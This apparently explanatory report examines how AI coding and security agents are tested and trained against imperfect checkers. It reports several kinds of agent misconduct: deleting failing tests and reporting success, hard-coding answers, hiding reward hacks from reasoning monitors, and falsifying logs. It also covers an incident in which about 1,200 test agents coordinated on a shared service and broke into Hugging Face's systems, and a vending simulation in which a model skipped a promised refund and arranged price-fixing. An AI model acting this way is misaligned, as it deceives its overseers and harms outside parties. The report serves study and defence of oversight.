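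Suppose a company lets an agent work alone if it cheats on fewer than 10% of trial tasks. Fable 5.2 would qualify only with the line. If the company relied on the 7% rate and then gave the agent 1,000 similar tasks without the line, it would expect about 70 shortcuts and get about 340.

Removing the line from the trial would not fully solve the problem, because a model may still work out from an artificial-looking task that it is in a test. In that case, even the 34% is too low. This also makes models hard to compare, because a new model can score lower either by behaving better or by recognising more of the tests.

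peralice found some evidence for the second explanation. On an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did cheat, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. In some honeypot runs that looked honest at first, the model had also misreported the numbers used in its own code. peralice calls all of this very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. The added line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave, like the warnings in Roth and colleagues' experiment. For the company the result would be the same, because its ordinary tasks don't contain the line either.

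Anthropic's own tests point to the same problem. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for the related Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

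Anyone who sets an agent's autonomy from test results should therefore run some of the same tasks with and without signs that they are tests. If the agent performs very differently in the two conditions, its test results are a poor guide to ordinary work, and records of real use deserve more weight.

### Misreported success in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of such records by the AI research organisation Transluce. The study covered 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A language model checked each session for overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and for weakening a test or review process without the user's permission. Misconduct of either kind counted as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

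In one session, an agent updating a set of tests could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. Deleting a failing test lets the suite pass, so anyone relying on the automatic result would have seen nothing wrong.

The study's headline rate of about 2% comes from the public collection, where 1.8% of 4,788 sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% of 4,990 contained severe weakening of oversight. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and zero. The two collections involved different people and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, and a company should not assume that either rate applies to its own agents.

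At high volume, even the lower rate matters. At the public rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would get about 18 severe cases of overselling daily, or more than 6,500 a year. If its staff read a random 5% of sessions, they would see roughly one of the 18. At Transluce's own rate, the company would get about one severe case a day.

### What stronger tests cost and how much they help

Many of these failures came from weak tests, and hidden tests are the way of strengthening them that has the best evidence. They exposed both the table presented as a compiler and the database whose features did not work together. But somebody has to write them, and SpecBench needed an average of 93 per program on top of 59 visible tests. They also have to be kept where the agent can't access them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one way to do this,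 in which a separate evaluator runs in an isolated container and recalculates the result from data the agent can't see. Even then, hidden tests become less useful with repeated use, because an agent that learns which test it failed can start tailoring its work to that test when it tries again.

Showing the agent better tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler, as the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Better visible tests seem to help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, but they can't give it an ability it lacks.

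Developers can measure the strength of a suite with mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes meant to break the code and runs the suite after each one. In the first leap-year function, changing the 4 to a 2 makes every even year a leap year, yet all three tests still pass. The developer then knows to add a test for a year such as 2022. The main drawback is computing time. Trying 500 changes with a two-minute suite takes about 17 hours of machine time, although many of the runs can happen at once.

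Mutation testing only alters code that already exists. The first leap-year function has no rule for century years, so altering it is unlikely to lead anyone to test 1900. Similarly, if a compiler never checks for duplicate variables, mutation testing has no such check to alter.

Watching the test files is easy. A program can compare them before and after the agent's work, or run the original tests from a protected copy. This would have revealed the deleted test in Transluce's example. But that agent's task was to edit the tests, so banning all changes to them would have prevented the work. It is more practical to have a person review any test that an agent deletes or weakens. Watching the files would not reveal the table of stored answers, which left the tests unchanged.

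Telling agents not to cheat takes just as little effort. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without such instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time by solving the task honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the instructions backfired. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, so a company that monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

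Independent review can catch faults that no test covers, but good human review is expensive. FrontierCode's 150 tasks each took more than 40 hours of expert time to prepare. AI reviewers are cheaper, and the one in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat in short programs, but they are less dependable on larger jobs. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. A program can easily check whether a reviewer opened every file, but not whether it understood them.

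Having an agent review its own work is less promising. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small GPU programs, and 78.5% of the attempts improved the visible score without improving real performance. Asking the agent to look for signs of cheating after a random 15% of steps reduced this to 61.5%, but asking after 10% or 20% did not help. On a second benchmark, a self-review after every improvement raised the rate of such attempts from 44.1% to 64.8%.

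A company can estimate how much bad work its checks let through by having people review a random sample of the changes that passed. If reviewers find no faults in 100 changes, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 changes with no faults, and the review would have to be repeated whenever the model changes. For a company that accepts 100,000 changes a year, this is little work in return for letting agents work alone, but a team that accepts 400 would have to review most of its changes anyway.

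## Training models against imperfect checkers

Developers train most open reasoning models by giving them tasks with an answer key or a test suite and rewarding the attempts that pass, so a model can learn behavior that passes only because of a gap in the checker. If a company later uses the same kind of checker to decide whether an agent may work alone, it relies on a check that the agent has already learned to pass.

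### How the training works

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its most common form, which *Checking the Checkers* describes, it repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as a maths problem, and makes several attempts at it, for example eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program works out each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
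4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, and each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. None of the steps depends on how an attempt passed, so training reinforces a wrong answer that the checker accepts just as it reinforces a correct one.

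### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a model has two strategies for programming tasks. It usually writes real code, which is correct 20% of the time and passes the tests only when it is correct. In 1% of attempts, it instead hard-codes the tests' expected answers, which passes 90% of the time but never produces the requested program.

Of the first 1,000 attempts, 990 are honest and 198 of those pass. The other 10 use the trick and 9 of them pass. The trick accounts for 9 of the 207 accepted attempts, or 4.3%. To simplify the real training step, suppose the model's next attempts have the same mix of strategies as the accepted ones.

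| Round | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 31.9% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 47.9% | 53.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 76.4% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 86.4% | 1.0% |

In the first round of training, the checker passed 9 of 802 wrong attempts, a false-accept rate of about 1%. By the sixth round, the false-accept rate had risen to 86%, although nobody had changed the checker. Most of the model's wrong attempts were now of a kind the checker couldn't detect. Someone watching only the pass rate would have thought that training was going very well.

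The trick spreads quickly here because honest code rarely passes. If honest code passed 80% of the time, the trick would take about 40 rounds to reach half of all attempts, compared with about four in the table. In real training the honest strategy also improves, which slows the trick further, and the trick can't spread unless the model tries it at least once.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

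*Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies and concludes that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and repeat it.

Random errors in a checker mostly slow learning. If the checker passes right work at rate t and wrong work at rate a, the average reward is higher for right work by t − a. Training still favours right answers as long as this difference is positive. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from about 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% when all the verdicts were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance varies between models.

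Errors that a model can trigger at will are much more dangerous. When researchers planted an error that rewarded the word "python" in answers to arithmetic problems, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model did not exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because honest answers earned more reward.

Models also find checker errors that nobody planted. Performance collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems that used a language model as a yes/no judge, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. In another study, 94% of a model's answers shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which a different judge accepted.

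A model can sometimes change the checker itself. When researchers let models overwrite the test harness, the program that runs the tests, hacking peaked at 80 to 90% of attempts in some of them. Two of eight models learned to hack from scratch, and two of six learned after first being trained on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking.

Training the yes/no judge to reject the phrases that had fooled it cut the average number of false accepts per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. However, a new search still found phrases that got past the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

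A checker's record on a fixed set of examples is hard to interpret once models are trained against it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents that use a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The checker compares every action that changes something with a reference list. It requires exact matches for items such as identification numbers and uses a language model to judge free text, with added checks against hacking. On 450 hand-labelled recordings, 99% of the work it accepted was right, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. This strongly supports using exact checks wherever possible. But the checker is also meant for training, and a model rewarded for passing it may produce attempts unlike those 450 recordings.

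The survey's evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no studies that trained agents on long tasks.

### An experiment with a known true score

Developers usually can't measure how much quality they lose to a flawed checker, because they have no perfect checker for comparison. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. Models had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features were enough to settle each decision.

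A faithful explanation cites the features that mattered and no others. The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall R, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cited:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

One of the flawed checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features mattered. An explanation that cites exactly those three gets full marks on both the flawed checker and the true score. Adding five irrelevant features doesn't change the flawed checker's score, but it lowers precision to 3/8 and the true score to about 0.55.

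The model learned to pad its explanations in this way. After 150 training steps, the flawed checker gave it 0.940 on 96 new cases, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained the same model, starting from a true score of 0.731, against several other checkers. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Checker | Effect of training | True score at the end |
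|---|---|---|
| Exact | The explanations improved | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough | The model padded its explanations | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Looks only at whether the answer says "allow" or "block" correctly | Almost every attempt passed, so 137 of 150 steps taught nothing | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of the features at random | The errors drowned out the useful signal | 0.678 and 0.648 |
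| Uses a language model to read the explanations | No measurable harm | 0.865 |

So in this task a language model was a better training checker than a precise program that asked the wrong question.

### Predicting the damage before training

Arunkumar and colleagues propose auditing a checker before training against it. The auditor prepares explanations of known quality, some precise, some padded and some wrong, and measures how often the checker prefers the worse of two, counting ties as half. This *selection error* was 0.208 for the checker that rewarded padding and 0.504, no better than chance, for the one that looked only at the decision. The auditor also records whether the checker tends to score work too high or too low.

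The paper's claim is that these measurements predict which kind of failure will follow. The audit is not quite sufficient alone, because the prediction also needs a short pilot run to show how often the attempts in a group receive different rewards. If they rarely do, the model will learn little, however the checker ranks them. In the original experiments, the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

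loss ≈ β × s × u,

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps in which rewards differed. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the formula gives a loss of 0.18 for a generous checker and 0.08 for a harsh one. A harsh checker mostly wastes good work, while a generous one can reward a bad habit.

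Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the fact to 13 runs of one 4-billion-parameter model. They then repeated the experiment with different software and two models. The checker that rewarded padding did harm in all 10 of its new runs, by more than two standard errors in 7, and generous checkers again did more harm for a given selection error. But the harm was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit therefore looks useful for choosing between checkers but can't yet predict how much harm a bad one will do.

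The researchers had expected the model to exploit the language-model judge, whose scores seemed too generous at first. The audit showed instead that the judge rarely preferred a worse explanation, and training against it did no measurable harm. In most fields, preparing the examples would be the hard part of such an audit. Access-control rules let researchers calculate how good an explanation is, but somebody would have to judge the quality of sample business strategies by hand.

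### When a leaky test suite does little harm

The accidental gaps in ordinary test suites may be less dangerous than these experiments suggest. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and five used about 100 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang registered the main analyses in advance, which prevents a researcher from picking the analysis with the most striking result.

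The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stronger tests. But on new tasks, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better, and the difference was at most 0.75 points at 95% confidence. False accepts did not become more common over 400 steps or in a continuation to 800 steps. Two other small models gave similar results.

The weak tests rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the first model that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. But the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and there was no sign of deliberate tricks. Training seems to have left existing mistakes uncorrected without teaching new ones.

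Zhang also audited the untrained model by taking 16 of its programs per task and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Tasks with more of these programs in the audit also tended to have more of them during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could use a small audit like this to decide which tests to repair first.

Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and runs of this length. A larger model might discover tricks that these models could not.

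### Why training spreads some errors and suppresses others

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. In one condition every problem had its own wrong answer, and in another all 64 shared the same one. Both conditions allowed the same number of false accepts.

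Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems had the same wrong answer, the figure ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs. The gap was much wider under the sampled-group method described above, where the figure fell by 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

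The number of problems that share a wrong answer matters because the same parameters handle every problem. Suppose the checker accepts 37 as the answer to 7 × 8 but rejects it for every other problem. Whenever the model answers 37 to another problem, it gets no reward, and the resulting adjustment makes 37 less likely for 7 × 8 too. If the checker accepts 37 for every problem, each time the model answers 37, that answer becomes more likely for all of them, and no rejection counteracts this. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

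Training can amplify a wrong answer if the model gives it mostly on problems where the checker accepts it. If the model gives the same answer on many problems where the checker rejects it, training tends to suppress it. With the largest training steps, however, even isolated errors spread.

This affects which faults a developer should fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of false accepts from a checker. Removing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate with larger training steps. A developer who counted only false accepts would have rated the two repairs as equal.

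Their explanation fits the larger studies. Overwriting a test harness works on every task, while exploiting a gap in one task's tests usually helps only on that task. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody has measured this kind of sharing in a real language model, and because a shared error in the toy model means the same answer. A real model could reuse a method that gives different answers. For example, it could store the expected answers for any task whose tests it can see, even though each task needs a different table. Gaps that seem unrelated may therefore all be exploitable by the same method.

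On this evidence, training is most likely to make an error more common if the model already makes it by chance, it earns more reward than doing the task properly, and it passes the checker on many tasks.

### Training on written reasoning

Developers can also penalise shortcuts when they detect them, but a model can learn to evade the detector instead of giving up the shortcut. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, which it produces before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

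During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and a monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks would have missed these.

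In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning hacking. The first run was small and not part of any production model's training, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

### Reusing the training checker to grant autonomy

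Suppose a company uses the same test suite to decide whether the coding model from the first example may work alone after its six rounds of training. 86% of the model's attempts pass, but only 1% of all attempts are right. A pass was good evidence before training, when 96% of passing attempts were right, but after training only about 1% of them are.

Passing a checker is therefore weaker evidence if the model was trained against it. How much weaker depends on the errors the model could exploit. With Lean's kernel and a carefully reviewed theorem, there is very little to exploit, so the same check can be used both to train the model and to verify its work. In Zhang's experiment, a pass lost only a little of its value as evidence, because training did not make false accepts more common. With a language-model judge that accepts empty answers, a high pass rate could be worthless as evidence.

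The obvious remedy is to keep some checks out of training, such as hidden tests or human review of a sample, and compare their results with the training checker's. If a model passes 90% of the time on the training checker and 60% on an equally difficult new one, the company should use the lower figure to decide how much autonomy to grant and find out what caused the gap.

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that were trained against one language-model judge and learned to fool a separate judge that researchers used as the standard of quality. In another study, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. Adding AI judges may therefore provide much less protection than adding the same number of independent judges would.

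A score that combines several qualities can hide a learned habit even when the score is accurate. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access-control policies that it had not seen in training. It had the highest overall score of the models they compared because it cited almost every feature, which gave it very high recall. Its precision was tied for the lowest, and only someone who checked precision separately would have noticed the padding.

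Companies that buy an agent often don't know which checkers its developer used. They can't assume that a public benchmark is new to the model, so tests based on their own unpublished work are safer. If they send the failures back to the developer for further training, they will need new tests for the next version.

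## When only the result is checked: the attack on Hugging Face and other cases

In most of the cases so far, the worst effect of a weak check was that somebody accepted bad work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a goal that a program could check by comparing two strings of text. The harm was entirely outside the result, and it arose partly because the agents believed somebody would check their methods.

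### The benchmark and its two scorers

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real security flaws in widely used software. Each task gives an agent a program and an input that triggers a known flaw in it. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack on a copy of the program running on a test server. The server holds a secret string, called the flag, that only someone who has broken in should be able to read. Submitting the right flag is meant to prove that the attack worked, but it does not show which flaw the agent used.

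The published benchmark therefore adds a second check by an AI judge. After a program confirms the flag, the judge reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack relied on the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 120 of them by the intended route, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 157 of them by the intended route. A scorer that checked only the flag would have accepted all 210 of GPT-5.5's captures, though 43% of them broke the rules of the task.

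Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. Their understanding, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But OpenAI's instructions told the agents to use only the assigned flaw and said that any other approach would fail. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected a judge to examine their records.

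Some of the tasks were impossible, because not every flaw can be turned into an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not have a working attack for every task. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's makers that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the assigned flaw. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Nobody set impossible tasks on purpose, but an agent given one could pass only by cheating.

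### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for days. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could use a shared service for installing software. Agents with impossible tasks searched this service for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents there, and turned it into a message board. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

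Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. Any of them could have submitted it and passed, but they expected a judge to reject a flag obtained this way. They therefore tried to make it look legitimate by replacing the target software, falsifying the records of their own actions or tampering with the grading. One agent assigned much of this work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest.

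On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The agents broke in the next day, and more than 90% of the 533 then active on the board quickly joined the attack. About 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

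To find out what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI, in its own report, puts more weight on the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues' account fits the order of events better, since the agents could already calculate the flags, but the two motives overlapped, and many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

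OpenAI's agents generally knew that the attack was unauthorized. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Only three to six considered telling a person what was happening, and none did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had nobody to report to. In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents tried to stop the cheating.

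At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer and very rarely a person.

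Checking only results during training had probably encouraged such behaviour before the test began. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs for the main model in the attack.

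### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed seven questions with the company in advance. They looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt.

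The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and judging other agents too charitably. They did not notice it lying, but they can't rule that out. They could also have missed subtle tampering with the transcripts. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

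### When audits deter and when they encourage concealment

Economists have long studied when the threat of inspection deters wrongdoing. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) extends this work to AI agents that can hide what they did. In the paper's model, an agent decides whether to break a rule and how much to conceal the violation, while the company running the agent audits some runs at random and sets the penalty.

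A simplified version with invented numbers gives the main results. Suppose a task has no legitimate solution. Stopping earns 0 points, and cheating earns 100. An audit detects open cheating 90% of the time. Concealment costs the agent 10 points but cuts the detection rate to 30%. A detected cheat loses the 100 points and suffers no other penalty. If the company audits a share *p* of runs, the average payoffs are

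open cheating: 100 − 0.9*p* × 100

concealed cheating: 90 − 0.3*p* × 100.

| Share of runs audited | Open cheating pays | Concealed cheating pays | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 87 | Cheat openly | 9% |
| 15% | 86.5 | 85.5 | Cheat openly | 13.5% |
| 20% | 82 | 84 | Conceal | 6% |
| 50% | 55 | 75 | Conceal | 15% |
| 100% | 10 | 60 | Conceal | 30% |

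When the company raises the audit rate from 15% to 20%, the agent starts concealing its cheating, and the chance of catching it falls by more than half. Anyone counting only detected cases would think the stricter policy had worked. Even if the company audits every run, the agent gets 60 points for concealed cheating and none for stopping. Gans and Holden add that concealment can increase the harm to outsiders. This happened to Hugging Face, which the agents attacked largely to learn how to hide their cheating.

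A company, however, writes the agent's training objective, so it can make the penalty exceed the reward by enough that rare audits deter cheating. With a penalty of *S* points, the expected gain from concealed cheating is 90 − 0.3*pS*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 300/*S*. A penalty of 1,000 points deters the agent if the company audits just over 30% of runs, and a penalty of 10,000 points deters it if the company audits just over 3%.

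But large penalties work only if evidence survives the concealment. If the agent can erase all of it, the detection rate falls from 30% to zero, and the agent gains 90 points from concealed cheating whatever the penalty. Large penalties also fail if the agent can find out in advance which runs the company will audit. Suppose it loses 5 points by finding out, then cheats only in unaudited runs. Its average gain is 100(1 − *p*) − 5, which stays positive until the company audits 95% of runs, however large the penalty.

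Credit for stopping reduces what the agent gains by cheating, so it can help even where evidence is weak. At an audit rate of 50%, an agent would prefer stopping for 80 points to concealed cheating for 75. Without any credit, an agent that can lose only the reward never does worse on an impossible task by trying a violation that takes no effort than by stopping.

Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation in the July incident survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. But the penalty was too small, and the audit decision was made too early. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, and those that thought they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. OpenAI had also fixed its scorer in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it.

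*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident, attributes the danger to agents expecting an audit, being able to reach the record it will use, and doubting that it will catch them. In that model, putting the record out of reach would make the audit safe. Agents must also believe that it is out of reach, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to edit logs even after concluding that these were not the ones that counted.

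Both models assume that agents respond to their own payoffs. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, and penalizing an agent's own score may do less to deter that. Gans and Holden also caution that specifying a penalty does not necessarily change what an agent prefers.

### Other break-ins during tests

Other developers disclosed similar incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests,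 according to CNN and The Indian Express.

During an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, which did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

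A mistaken belief that nothing was real may therefore explain some of Anthropic's cases, but it doesn't explain the institute's well. Large groups of agents were not necessary either. OpenAI's case adds large-scale cooperation and an effort to deceive a scorer.

### A shop scored by its bank balance

Result-only checks have the same weakness in ordinary business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, which a program can read instantly.

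*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. The model also promised a customer a refund for an expired item and never paid it. It offered suppliers exclusive deals while buying from their rivals, and in a version with several competing agents it organised price-fixing. These actions all raised the balance or were meant to, so the score rewarded misconduct.

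The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and it appeared to know that the shop was simulated. It might behave better in a real one. Some of the misconduct would be easy to check, since a program can compare the refunds an agent has promised with the refunds it has paid. Price-fixing is harder to check, because someone has to read the agents' messages and recognise an agreement.

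### Was it only a failure of containment?

The agents could not have harmed Hugging Face if the sandbox had contained them, and OpenAI missed several signs that it was failing to do so. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the same kind of shared service since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The company believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for these conditions.

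Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in. But if agents need containment and monitoring even when a program can check their answers by comparing text, a checkable goal is not enough for autonomy, and the strongest version of the principle is false. Containment also doesn't change the agents' motives. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will soon be much better at finding holes. And agents in a perfect sandbox could still have submitted calculated flags, giving OpenAI a false measure of their hacking ability.

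A defender of the principle could reply that OpenAI never checked the real goal, which was to attack the target through the assigned flaw. The published judge would have made the scores more accurate but probably would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents already believed that such a judge would read their records and treated a stricter check on the result as another obstacle to get around.

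The modest version of the principle still holds, because it allows an agent's access and the stakes to outweigh the quality of a check. These agents were skilled at hacking, their usual safeguards were switched off, and they shared a service that offered a way out of the sandbox, so a reliable check on the flag did not justify giving them so much freedom.

### Checking the means as well

Some rules about how an agent reaches its goal can be checked afterward. Wang and colleagues compared the ExploitGym judges with human experts on 58 runs, and the better judge agreed with the experts every time. With a sample that small, its true error rate could still be as high as 5%. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents in those runs were not known to be trying to deceive the judge. The judge is also instructed only to determine whether the attack used the assigned flaw, not to look for damage elsewhere.

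Such a judge also needs a record that the agent can't alter. For this reason, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on cheating by AI models, logged every action and kept the log out of the agents' reach. It concludes that an evaluation based on an agent's own report will miss most of this kind of cheating.

A program can also enforce a rule before the agent acts. "Connect only to the assigned server" is easy to enforce this way, and OpenAI's network controls did block direct connections to the internet. But the agents were allowed to connect to the software service, and they could use that connection either to install a package or to leave a message. To catch the misuse, a checker would have had to examine what the agents were sending.

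OpenAI already offers customers a tool of this kind, in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions before they take place. When OpenAI ran the tool on records of the incident, it identified most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In a new test, standard product instructions also cut the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Both results are preliminary, and OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. They suggest that much of the misconduct was detectable from the agents' actions, even though none of it was detectable from the flag.

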